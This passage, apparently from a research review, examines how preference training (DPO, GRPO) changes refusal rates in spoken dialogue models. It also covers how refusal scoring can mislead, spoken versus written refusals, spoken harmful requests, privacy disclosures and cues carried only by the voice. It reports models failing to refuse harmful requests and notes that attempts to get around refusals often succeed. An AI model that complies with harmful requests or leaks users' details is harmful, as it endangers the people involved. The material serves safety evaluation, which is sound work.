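| Final method | 97.1 | 15 | 99.5 |

Full-token DPO lowered VITA-Audio's refusal rate by 29.1 points, and restricting DPO to text tokens recovered only 6.3 of them. On OpenAudioBench, the same restriction recovered nearly all of the lost points. Training on speech tokens therefore seems to explain most of the damage to the model's answers on that benchmark but little of the damage to its refusals. A developer who looked only at OpenAudioBench would have concluded that text-token DPO left the model practically unchanged, when it was failing to refuse almost five times as many harmful requests as before DPO.

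Under GRPO, the choice of tokens made no difference to the score. The small rise from 94.1% to 96.3% could be due to chance, but GRPO showed no sign of the losses that DPO caused. Kimi-Audio failed to refuse about 60 requests after full-token DPO, but refused every request after full-token GRPO. Kimi-Audio had no text-token DPO run, so the finding about token choice rests on a single model, trained once with each method.

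AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. SFT raised VITA-Audio's refusal rate but also made it worse at answering ordinary questions, so some of the rise could come from a general reluctance to answer. WavAlign's 18 tests do not include one like XSTest, which uses harmless requests to check for this.

The scoring is also crude. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue et al., 2024) counts a reply as a refusal only if it contains a preset phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". Nonsense therefore counts as a failure to refuse, and full-token DPO may have produced a fair amount of it. Nonsense is a less likely explanation for the text-token DPO result, because answer quality stayed roughly level. However, that model's empathy rating on VStyle rose from 4.01 to 4.38, and a reply that expresses concern and suggests getting help might decline without using any of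 the preset phrases. *VocalBench* (2025) avoids this problem by using a language model to check, from the question and the reply, whether the reply refuses or redirects.

### Why DPO may have weakened refusals

WavAlign's training data included only 74 unsafe requests (31 from PKU-Safe and 43 from a set of unsafe questions), about 0.5% of the total. This small share can't fully explain the lower refusal rates, because SFT used the same instructions and produced the highest rate.

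For an unsafe question, SFT trains the model to copy a reference reply, which is presumably a refusal, whereas DPO reinforces whichever of the model's own replies scored highest. None of the judging prompts that Chen and colleagues publish mentions harm, and under the content prompt the judge checks whether an answer "directly" addresses the question or evades it. A judge following these instructions could reasonably give a refusal a low score and a detailed harmful answer a high one. Gemini, the judge, may have penalized harmful answers anyway, but the paper does not report how it scored answers to the unsafe questions.

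Few DPO pairs can have contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer. If VITA-Audio refused each unsafe training question 94.1% of the time, independently across its eight sampled replies, the chance that it refused all eight times would be

$$0.941^8\approx 0.61$$

That leaves about 28 questions with at least one non-refusal, and fewer if the non-refusals were concentrated on particular questions. DPO may therefore have weakened refusals mostly through the thousands of pairs on ordinary questions, which could have taught the model to prefer full answers to evasive ones.

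The judge's criteria can't be the whole explanation either, since GRPO used a similar judge and kept the refusals. GRPO's limits on how far the model can move may have preserved the refusals. Chen and colleagues did not test any of these explanations. They could distinguish between the explanations by repeating both versions of DPO after either relabeling the unsafe pairs so that the refusal always wins or adding several thousand such pairs.

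Even a judge with an explicit safety criterion might not have been enough. Wu and colleagues used one for Moshi, but training on the preference pairs that corrected only content lowered the model's safety score.

### A written refusal and a spoken one

Like the rest of VoiceBench, AdvBench is scored on the text a model writes. Chen, Yue and colleagues chose to score text because some of the assistants they compare cannot speak, but the user of a voice assistant hears the audio. If a model writes "I can't help with that" and the audio loses the end of "can't", the user hears an offer to help instead of a refusal.

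A slip like this wouldn't give the user the harmful information, though. To explain something dangerous aloud after refusing in writing, a model would have to produce speech with content that isn't in its text tokens, and text-guided models tend to speak poorly without text. A written refusal is therefore probably a good guide to what the user hears when a request needs a long answer, but a weaker one when the answer is short. If someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, the spoken answer can do harm just by dropping the word "not".

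The written score is the least reliable guide to the audio after full-token DPO. That training badly damaged VITA-Audio's voice, and StepFun's team had seen text and speech stop matching after DPO on all tokens. Some of the 182 unrefused requests may have led to unintelligible speech, and some written refusals may have been garbled when spoken.

Researchers could easily check whether a model's spoken and written replies both refuse a request. They would transcribe the audio, apply the same refusal test to the transcript and the written reply, and count how often the results differ. No published study of a spoken dialogue model appears to have done this, though developers may have done so privately.

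*Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025) measures toxicity in transcripts of the audio that text-to-speech systems produce. Two conventional systems never refused to read harmful text aloud, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-audio, which is built on a language model, rejected more than 80% of the harmful text in one dataset. If a voice assistant passes its finished text to a conventional speech system, its safety therefore depends entirely on that text.

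### Harmful requests made aloud

The form of the request can matter as well as the form of the reply. In 2024, Chen, Yue and colleagues gave voice assistants the AdvBench requests both as text and as synthetic speech. The table shows how often some of the assistants refused, judged from their written replies:

| Assistant | Written request (%) | Spoken request (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 98.5 | 11.3 |
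| VITA, a predecessor of VITA-Audio | 95.2 | 26.7 |
| Mini-Omni | 86.3 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Whisper, then Llama 3.1 8B | 96.5 | 98.1 |

LLaMA-Omni and the chain in the last row use the same text model. The model refused nearly every request when Whisper transcribed the speech first, but only about one in nine when it was connected directly to speech in LLaMA-Omni. Starting from a safe text model was evidently not enough to preserve the refusals, although Qwen2-Audio shows that the loss was avoidable.

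For plainly harmful requests, newer models have mostly closed this gap. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of six models, including Kimi-Audio and Gemini 3 Pro. The open models and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of such requests. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of them in written English and 92.1% in clear speech. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compared the toxicity of replies to the same prompts in writing and in speech. The differences were small, with Phi-4 somewhat more toxic after spoken prompts and Qwen2 after written ones.

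Other protections carry over less well from text to speech. When Wang and colleagues had users ask models to repeat, format or save details such as account numbers, Gemini 3 Pro disclosed them in 23.9% of written cases and 77.7% of clearly spoken ones. Attempts to get around refusals still often succeeded, in both writing and speech. A high AdvBench score therefore reflects only one narrow kind of safety.

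### Risks that only the voice reveals

Some requests are harmless as text but risky because of who is speaking. For example, an adult who asks how to change a ceiling light can be given instructions, but a child should be told to get an adult to do it. Wang and colleagues created such requests, confirmed that each transcript was harmless by itself, and changed only the voice. They gave a reply credit if it named the vocal cue and then either warned the user or declined. They had reminded the models in general terms that the speaker's voice might matter.

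| Model | Child's voice (%) | Angry voice (%) | Slurred voice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.5 | 16.3 | 76.1 |
| Text models with the cue in writing | 92.5 | 88.8 | 100.0 |

The last row takes the safest result from three text models, so the comparison favors text models, but it shows that the appropriate response was not hard to find once the cue was explicit. GPT-4o-Audio answered every request spoken in a child's voice as if an adult had made it. Kimi-Audio answered only 17.5% of the angry requests directly, but this low score partly reflects poor replies, since about 81% of its replies were broken, off-topic or too generic to earn credit.

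Synthetic voices don't seem to explain the failures. With human recordings, the average score for angry voices rose only from 5.5% to 8.5%. The leading models could usually identify the cue when Wang and colleagues asked about it directly, but they did not use it when answering.

Preference training could address this, and a text-token loss might be enough, because the safer reply uses different words. But the judge needs the user's audio, or at least a reliable label for the speaker's age and state. Wu and colleagues' judge received only transcripts of the user's speech, so it would have rated clear instructions to a child as helpful.

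Harm in the model's own tone is harder to train away. "Well done" can be praise or contempt, but a judge that reads only the transcript can't tell which, and a loss on text tokens can barely affect the tone. Training against contempt would need speech tokens in the loss and a judge that reliably detects it in audio, but the audio judges in WavAlign were weak at ranking voices. *Spirit LM* leaves toxic sarcasm to future work.
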